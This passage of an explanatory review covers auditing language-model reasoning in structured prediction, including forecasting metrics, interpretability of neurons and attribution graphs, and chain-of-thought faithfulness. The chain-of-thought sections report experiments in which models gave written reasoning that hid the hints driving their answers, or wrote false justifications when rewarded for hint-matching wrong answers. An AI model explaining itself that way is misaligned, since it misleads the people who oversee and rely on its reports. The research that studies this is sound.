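# Auditing large language model reasoning in structured prediction tasks

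## Structured prediction, language models and what an audit asks

Structured prediction is the branch of machine learning whose outputs have several connected parts, such as the parse tree of a sentence, a graph or a completed form. Researchers used to train a separate model for each task, but many now use a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models often predict well, but they seldom provide a reliable account of why they gave one answer rather than another. An audit examines, from outside the system, how a prediction came about and whether the evidence justified it. A hospital might want an audit before it copies extracted diagnoses into a registry, and a bank might want one before it declines a payment.

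*Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2026) defines structured prediction strictly, as predicting "several individual but related components" of one object. Because the components are related, answers that each look reasonable can be impossible together. For example, coreference resolution is the task of working out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. If phrase A matches B and B matches C, then A has to match C, but a model that judges each pair separately has no way to enforce this.

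Their other test used tweets by members of the US Congress. The model had to label the moral theme of each tweet, such as care or harm, and the role of each person or thing in it, and the roles had to fit the theme. When prompted for each part separately, GPT-5 returned roles that didn't fit the theme 735 times and gave two entities in one tweet the same role 82 times. Pauk and Pacheco then passed the model's scores to an integer linear program, a standard optimisation method that finds the highest-scoring combination of labels that satisfies every constraint. This necessarily removed all the violations. It also raised macro F1 on the roles, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common labels equally, from 0.456 to 0.473.

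In a wider sense, structured prediction also includes predictions from structured inputs, such as a graph or a row of a table, even when the output is a single label. Auditors face much the same difficulty in both cases.

### Three tasks

A temporal knowledge graph is a set of dated facts of the form (subject, relation, object, time), such as (Germany, sign agreement, Denmark, 2023-06-02), an example from *Chain-of-History Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting* (2024). Forecasting on such a graph means ranking candidates for the hidden object of a later fact. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues, 2023) uses the query (Super Bowl, Champion, ?, 2023), where the history lists the champions of earlier years and the correct answer is Kansas City.

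Table classification assigns a row to a class. A row might record that a person is 50 years old and works in the private sector, plus a dozen other details, and the class might be whether that person repays a loan. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026) classifies payment records at Visa that have hundreds of columns. Visa does not disclose what the two classes mean, only that one is extremely rare.

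Extraction turns a document into fields. For example, given a clinic note that reads "ILD of uncertain etiology, on nintedanib, never admitted to hospital", a model should output yes for interstitial lung disease and no for respiratory hospitalisation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on ten yes/no questions of this kind, using notes from 100 patients at a Stanford lung clinic. Seven of the models did about as well as three specialist physicians, whose accuracy was 96.2%. Some extraction tasks have many more fields. In *LEAF*, a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, the model has to read each patient record and mark each of 35 symptoms as present, absent or not mentioned.

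### From structure to text and back

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a few digits. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The graph or row must therefore be converted to text before it can be included in the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

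Converting a table row to text can be very simple. TabLLM, an early system from 2023, wrote sentences such as "The age is 39", while *TabSHAP* (2026) uses the terser "age:50 workclass:private". At Visa, a row takes 600 to 1,300 tokens. Conversion works worst for numbers. Dou and colleagues turn 3.125 into the integer 3125, which the model's tokenizer splits into "312" and "5", so the tokens no longer explicitly preserve the order of the original values.

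Lee and colleagues write each past fact on its own line, year first, and end the prompt with an unfinished line for 2023. The Chain-of-History prompt gives the date of the German–Danish agreement as "the 153rd day", because a model given the real date might just recall the event from its training text.

In *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, Wang (2026) sorts language-model work on these graphs into prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting often relies on in-context learning, in which the prompt contains examples or past facts and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Fine-tuning continues training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the parameters.

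Whether a language model is fine-tuned can matter a great deal. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on billions of rows. At the false-alarm rate Visa works with, it caught 38.3% of the rare class, against 37.5% for the company's production model and 11.8% for the best of the other classifiers they tested. Frontier language models without fine-tuning caught 0.00% on a sample of 10,000 rows. Fine-tuning seems to matter less for extraction. Chen and colleagues did none, while in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B got every field of a report right 90.0% of the time on average, about as good as a second human annotator.

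The answer comes back as text, or as something computed from the token probabilities. For a two-class table, Dou and colleagues take the model's raw scores $z_0$ and $z_1$ for the tokens "0" and "1" and compute

$$s = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}},$$

the probability of the positive class. A ranked list takes more contrivance, since "Kansas City" spans several tokens and has no single probability. Lee and colleagues put a number in front of each candidate in the history, read off the probabilities of those numbers as the next token, and sort. An entity that never appears in the history therefore cannot be the answer. Many proprietary models hide their token probabilities altogether, as Pauk and Pacheco note, and users of those have to fall back on asking repeatedly and counting the replies.

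Lee and colleagues' results already hint at the audit problem. GPT-NeoX, the open model they tested, came close to the median of systems trained specially for the task. When they replaced all names with arbitrary numbers, accuracy changed by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the model was probably using patterns in the listed facts rather than recalling anything about football. It also beat two simple rules, choosing the most frequent past object and choosing the most recent one. The experiments do not establish which patterns it used.

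### Scoring a ranked list

Forecasting papers mostly report Hits@k and MRR. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer lands in the top k. MRR, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank. For n queries with ranks $r_1, \dots, r_n$, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, write them as

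$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r_i \le k], \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If the correct answers to three queries rank 1st, 4th and 20th, Hits@1 is 1/3, or 0.33, and Hits@10 is 2/3, or 0.67. MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. If the last answer dropped from 20th place to 2,000th, Hits@10 would not change and MRR would fall by less than 0.02, so both scores mostly reflect correct answers near the top of the list.

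Researchers often remove other true answers from the list before they score a model's ranking. For example, several basketball teams clinch a playoff place in the same year, so a model that ranks Milwaukee above the Lakers has made no mistake if both clinched one. Hoyt and colleagues also warn against comparing scores between graphs of different sizes. Their test graphs range from 14 entities to about 40,000, and in the smallest, a random ordering puts the correct answer in the top ten 71% of the time.

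A good score may not reflect forecasting, either. In *TKGB*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a baseline that ignores time and needs no training. It predicts objects that have already occurred with the query's subject and relation, then adds other objects linked to the subject. Its average Hits@10 was 81.2% of a leading trained model's. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether a system is forecasting or repeating past objects.

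### The four questions

An auditor examining a single prediction wants to know which evidence the system used, what rule it applied to get from that evidence to the answer, whether the same input would produce the same answer again, and whether someone can correct an error at its source.

In an invented example, the query is (Norland, sign agreement, ?, 20 June), and the graph holds two recent facts: Norland hosted a visit from Sudmark on 12 June and criticised Ostia on 15 June. A symbolic reasoner, a program that applies explicit rules to explicit facts, has the rule that if X hosted a visit from Y in the past thirty days, X signs an agreement with Y. The "if" part is the rule's body and the prediction is its head. The visit from Sudmark matches the body, so the program returns Sudmark. Of 40 earlier visits in the data, 30 were followed by an agreement within thirty days, so the rule's confidence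 is 30/40, or 0.75. *Large Language Models-guided Dynamic Adaptation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence this way in words, but its printed formula has the fraction upside down.

Here the auditor can answer every question. The evidence is the visit of 12 June, and the auditor can read the rule. Running the program again on the same facts gives Sudmark again. If a clerk miscoded the visit and the delegation came from Ostia, correcting that one fact changes the prediction and any others that relied on it. The prediction may still be wrong, since a quarter of such visits led to nothing, but a critic knows exactly what to dispute. Rule learners from the University of Mannheim produce answers of this form for real queries.

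If a language model is given the same two facts in a prompt and also replies "Sudmark", the reply doesn't show what the answer was based on. The model could have used either fact, both, or something it learned in training. The literature review in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) finds the evidence unclear on which parts of a prompt a model uses, even for ordinary table rows. As for the rule, Wang and colleagues object that it is unclear which temporal patterns contribute to a language model's result, and two years later Wang still calls most existing approaches largely opaque.

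People can sometimes set up a language model so that its outputs are repeatable, but an answer alone does not show whether the model would give it again. Lee and colleagues got identical outputs on every run because they ran an open model on their own machines and always took the most probable token. Chen and colleagues ran every note and question ten times to measure consistency, and some of their hosted models had a randomness setting that users could not change. The hosting service for the OpenAI models also did not report the exact version that had produced an answer.

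Correcting errors is harder still. Anyone can fix a wrong fact in the prompt, but they must then test whether the answer changes in the right way. Chen and colleagues refined their instructions to the model like this. A physician read the wrong answers, adjusted the wording and tried again, usually three to five times, until the model got all ten practice notes right. If the error is in the model's parameters, there is no single entry to edit, and Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to keep retraining a model as new facts arrive.

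### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model asked for its reasons usually gives a plausible explanation, meaning one that people find convincing. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case, especially where the law gives people a right to reasons.

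Language models are good at producing plausible explanations, for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point to training on a vast range of human writing and then on human feedback, both of which push a model towards explanations that sound like a person's.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not have needed the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though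 the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two. Faithfulness remains so difficult to measure that part of Sun's thesis evaluates the existing tests for it.

There are broadly two ways to get an explanation. The first is to explain an opaque model afterwards, for instance by fitting a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree that imitates the opaque model's predictions. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. The second is to build an inherently interpretable model, whose working parts people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for the second approach because it is safer. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that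 needs checking like any other. For example, researchers regarded attention weights, which record how heavily a network draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that.

Explicit rules pass such a check fairly easily when the program that applies them also makes the prediction. Removing the rule about visits, for example, takes Sudmark off the list. When a language model writes a rule beside its answer, that rule may not have produced the answer. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 stated decision rules that its own predictions did not follow.

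## Why a model's internal computation is hard to read

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Anyone who has a model's parameters can print out every number it computes, but one prediction takes billions of arithmetic steps, and the numbers have no labels.

### One query, layer by layer

Suppose a model has to forecast Norland's next agreement from an invented history, with one fact to a line as in Lee and colleagues' prompts:

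```
2018: Norland, sign agreement, Ostia
2019: Norland, sign agreement, Sudmark
2020: Norland, sign agreement, Ostia
2021: Norland, sign agreement, Ostia
2022: Norland, sign agreement, Sudmark
2023: Norland, sign agreement,
```

For simplicity, we assume each country's name is a single token. The model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Both parts add their results to the vector at each position.

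Attention consists of many heads working side by side. At position $i$, a head computes a vector $q_i$, known as a query (nothing to do with the forecasting query). For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it also computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then compares the query with each key to get a set of weights, and uses them to average the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

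where $d$ is the length of the query vector. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head gets its information, and values determine what information it gets.

The MLP is made of neurons, usually thousands in each layer. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the vector at its position. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final comma to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. For example, Ostia might get 0.5 and Sudmark 0.4, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all other tokens.

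In the symbolic reasoner described earlier, the rule about visits is a single line. A transformer has no equivalent line, only parameters, and it uses many of the same ones for this query as for a recipe or a sonnet. Training on news articles may have strengthened an association between visits and agreements, but that association could involve a very large number of parameters, most of which also affect other predictions.

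A pattern that the model picks up from the prompt is even harder to locate. In-context learning does not change the parameters, so anything the model learns from these five lines exists only in the activations of that run, which the software normally discards afterwards. An auditor with an open model can rerun the prompt and recover the same activations, but no file contains an entry such as "choose the latest partner".

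A model can also store relevant information at unexpected positions in the text. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, often stores important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, candidates for the final rhyme were already active at the line break before the second line. An auditor who examined only the positions of the country names might therefore miss part of what the model had computed about Norland.

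### The induction head

Researchers do understand a few mechanisms well, including induction heads, which are directly relevant to lists of repeated facts. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at the word "Aunt". Even a transformer with only two attention layers and no MLPs can predict "Sally".

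This takes two heads. One head, in the first layer, copies information about each token into the position that follows, so the vector at "Sally" includes the information that "Aunt" came just before. The induction head, in the second layer, computes a query at the final "Aunt" that matches the key at any position preceded by "Aunt". It therefore attends to "Sally", and its output raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. This may partly explain why GPT-NeoX forecast about as well when Lee and colleagues replaced all the names with numbers.

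In the Norland prompt, a country follows "sign agreement," on every earlier line, so an induction head finds five matches instead of one. Its output then depends on how it divides its attention. If each match gets a weight of 0.2, Ostia receives 0.6 in total and Sudmark 0.4. If the latest line gets 0.4 and the other four get 0.15 each, Sudmark comes out ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. The first split amounts to choosing the most frequent partner, and the second leans towards the most recent one, yet the only difference between them is a few attention scores. (These weights are invented, and a real model's answer combines the output of many heads.)

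Other patterns fit the list too. Norland signed with Sudmark in 2019 and then with Ostia in 2020. A model that continued this sequence would answer Ostia, but so would a model that counted frequencies, and the answer alone wouldn't show which method the model had used.

Both could well happen at once. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating in parallel on almost every prompt they examined, sometimes in competition. When they asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway led from Jordan to basketball, and a more general one promoted the names of sports. The existence of induction heads therefore doesn't settle how GPT-NeoX beat the frequency and recency rules.

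### Do neurons mean anything?

Early research suggested that a single neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes it hard for an auditor to list the concepts behind a prediction by looking at which neurons are active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a well-known case, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

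The usual explanation has been superposition. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons can represent each concept by a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 might mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". This scheme is occasionally ambiguous, because "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If language models work like this, an auditor can learn very little from the activation of any single neuron.

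Short of training a model with readable concepts from the start, researchers have to undo the mixing afterwards. They have mostly used sparse autoencoders for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expands a vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list. In a basic version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f,$$

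where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W_e$, $W_d$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many entries active at once. Each entry in $f$ is a candidate internal feature, meaning a direction or unit in the activations that responds to an identifiable concept. Researchers label each entry by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

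Decomposing a model with 512 neurons produced an internal feature that seemed to represent God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, published in September 2026, describes how optimism about this method had faded by 2024 and 2025. Different teams that decomposed the same model got different results, and a "God" feature might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no logical connection to God.

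Ameisen and colleagues ran into similar difficulties with a related method. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for an internal feature active on all of them, but found none. They also mislabelled features for arithmetic. One looked, from example passages, like a feature for sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could catch this error by running every two-digit addition problem, but an auditor can't test every possible diplomatic event.

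In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence and that the neurons were mostly understandable all along. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the early examples, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Other neurons seem to start with one job and add related ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

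In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and a different standard. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against treating the two figures as a like-for-like improvement. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

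In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote a certain Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

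In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the Goodfire team (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict their behaviour. AI agents described each neuron the team studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations the team examined increased Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%.

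An auditor who ignored the neurons a model doesn't need would still have a very large number left to examine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found this in 23 open models, using the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needs for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

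So the neuron debate has changed the audit problem but not solved it. If Cammarata is right, an auditor could learn that neurons for diplomacy, Sudmark and repeated lists were active when the model answered the Norland query. That would help identify the evidence behind the answer, but the auditor would still have to work out how thousands of readable neurons combined to favour one country over the other. Nanda also says in the Hindustan Times article that people may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it.

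Neurons may be more immediately useful for comparing models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in the models. Such a comparison could show that fine-tuning had given a forecasting model an unwanted behaviour, but not whether that behaviour affected a particular forecast.

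### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to show how internal features combine to produce one output. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin".

They first build a replacement model, which involves training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. "Cross-layer" means that an internal feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

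The imitation is imperfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

The next step is to fit the replacement to a single prompt. The researchers add the missing part of each reconstruction back in as an "error node", which makes the final output match Haiku's exactly but has no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights at the values from Haiku's own run. With these in place, the total input to an internal feature $t$ is a simple sum over the earlier nodes $s$:

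$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum becomes an edge in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm therefore removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels the remaining internal features and groups similar ones by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use both a two-step inference and a shortcut.

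All of this describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by altering activations inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they swapped the Texas features for Californian ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real. More general tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

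The Dallas prompt was also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. A single payment record at Visa is many times longer. Even if longer prompts took no extra time, 100 predictions at three hours each would take 300 hours. With the tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), outsiders can make these graphs for popular open-weight models, but someone still has to interpret them.

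For forecasts from a list of facts, the fixed attention weights are probably the most serious limitation. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the Aunt Sally prompt through Haiku, the graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally" and left out the match with "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head. A graph for the Norland query might likewise show that Haiku answered "Ostia" because "Ostia" was in the list, without showing why the three Ostia lines outweighed the two Sudmark ones. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap with a way to explain attention weights in terms of internal features and include this in the graphs.

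Two other weaknesses could matter for structured data. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, error nodes made up almost the entire graph, probably because the transcoder had been trained on little text like it. Rows of coded payment data are also unlike ordinary prose and might cause the same problem. The graphs also show only active internal features by default, so a forecast that depended on the absence of something, such as a recent visit, could be hard to trace.

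### Why one graph is not a rule

An attribution graph applies to a single prompt, because the error nodes and attention weights change with every input. The Dallas graph does not establish that Haiku finds other capitals in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues made a similar graph for Oakland and Sacramento, which suggests some generality, but they describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in one context but not whether it operates in others. The symbolic reasoner's rule about visits, by contrast, covers every pair of countries, and anyone can count how often it held in the past.

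The connections between internal features that stay the same across prompts might give a general account of a model's computation, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them difficult to interpret, partly because many have no real role in the model's behaviour. They had more success with addition, where they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them.

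Haiku adds by combining several partial shortcuts, which is not much like the method taught in schools. For 36 + 59, one pathway works out that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5, and another estimates the size of the total. The two combine to give 95, and almost no internal feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. Haiku uses these shortcuts even for addition, which is easier to study than a forecasting query because it has a known correct rule and a set of inputs small enough to test completely.

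Neurons may be a better starting point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. That would avoid the replacement model and its errors. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures, but they didn't compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

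Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's work had shifted over the past year towards research with nearer-term uses in safety. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out before they answer.

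## What a model's written reasoning shows about its prediction

Most language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is far easier to read than activations, so an auditor might hope to use it as a record of how the model reached its prediction. Users originally had to ask for it with an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write it by default, because their developers reward them in training for reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

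Given the five-line Norland history, a model might write:

```
Norland has signed with Ostia three times and with Sudmark twice.
Its latest agreement was with Sudmark.
Past frequency is the better guide, so the answer is Ostia.
```

Every statement about the history here is true, and the last line looks like a rule. But the model may have chosen Ostia before writing anything and then produced a justification. Or something else may have determined the choice, such as the order of the lines or an association between the two names in the training data.

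There is direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which Boppana and colleagues decoded a model's final answer from its activations much earlier in the chain than a monitor reading the text could detect it.

### Text that a model needs

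A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input to another pass through the layers. For a long calculation in which each step depends on the last, writing is therefore part of the computation. On an easy problem, the layers may be enough without the written steps, in which case the text doesn't contribute to the answer.

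An auditor can learn something about a prediction, though perhaps not everything, from text that the model needed to make it. Text the model didn't need may also be accurate, but it doesn't have to be. Auditors can't tell the two kinds apart by reading them, so researchers have devised experiments to do so.

### Planted hints

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that letter for the real question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the models'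 explanations never mentioned the ordering and justified whichever option the model had picked, including wrong ones.

In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with a more explicit hint, such as a statement in the prompt that the answer is C. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also ran an experiment, which Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes, in which they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

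These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. Exame reports that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still accurately describe the calculation it then did.

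Another measurement does not depend on whether the model mentions the hint. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 stories in which most readers thought the narrator had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching its final answer. When the prompt suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. The hint had mostly decided the answer, so what the model wrote next made little difference, even if it wrote about the hint.

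Hint tests have a limitation for audits. The tester knows what the hint is, but someone examining a payment record with hundreds of columns doesn't know which column is acting as a hint.

### Corrupting a step

Another approach is to alter the model's written steps. Lanham and colleagues (2023) removed steps from the chain of reasoning, or cut it short and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the missing text.

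In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested what a model does when its written reasoning contains an error. They started with questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a number or ruling out the correct option, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

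| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On school maths problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite a wrong step in its reasoning, so the step can't have determined the answer. On harder questions, it followed the error much more often. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning matters more as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability.

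The three sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the study included several controls. Changing a number caused errors in 64.5% of continuations on a difficult set of arithmetic problems, against 3.9% on school maths. Within the exam questions, which share one format, the figure ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". DeepSeek's model fits the pattern less well, perhaps because it learned to check its own work during training.

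The raw figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample by hand and put the share of followed errors at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. That is still higher than for the exam questions (15%) or school maths (0%). All three models are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

The "global facts" result may also have another explanation. These questions require knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may rely on a confident false statement in its own text, much as it might rely on a hint. The experiment shows that the text can change the answer, but not that the model needed the text or that the text described its reasoning. Jia and Mu state that they tested only the text's influence on the answer.

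### Which steps matter

Corrupting a step puts words in the model's mouth that it would never have written. Du and colleagues left the reasoning alone and measured how much each step had contributed. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and all the reasoning before step $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the probability that the model ends up at its original final answer if it continues from there. The importance of step $a_t$, which they call its advantage, is

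$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t \circ a_t) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t \circ a_t$ is the same text with the step added. They estimated each probability by having the model continue 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the original answer.

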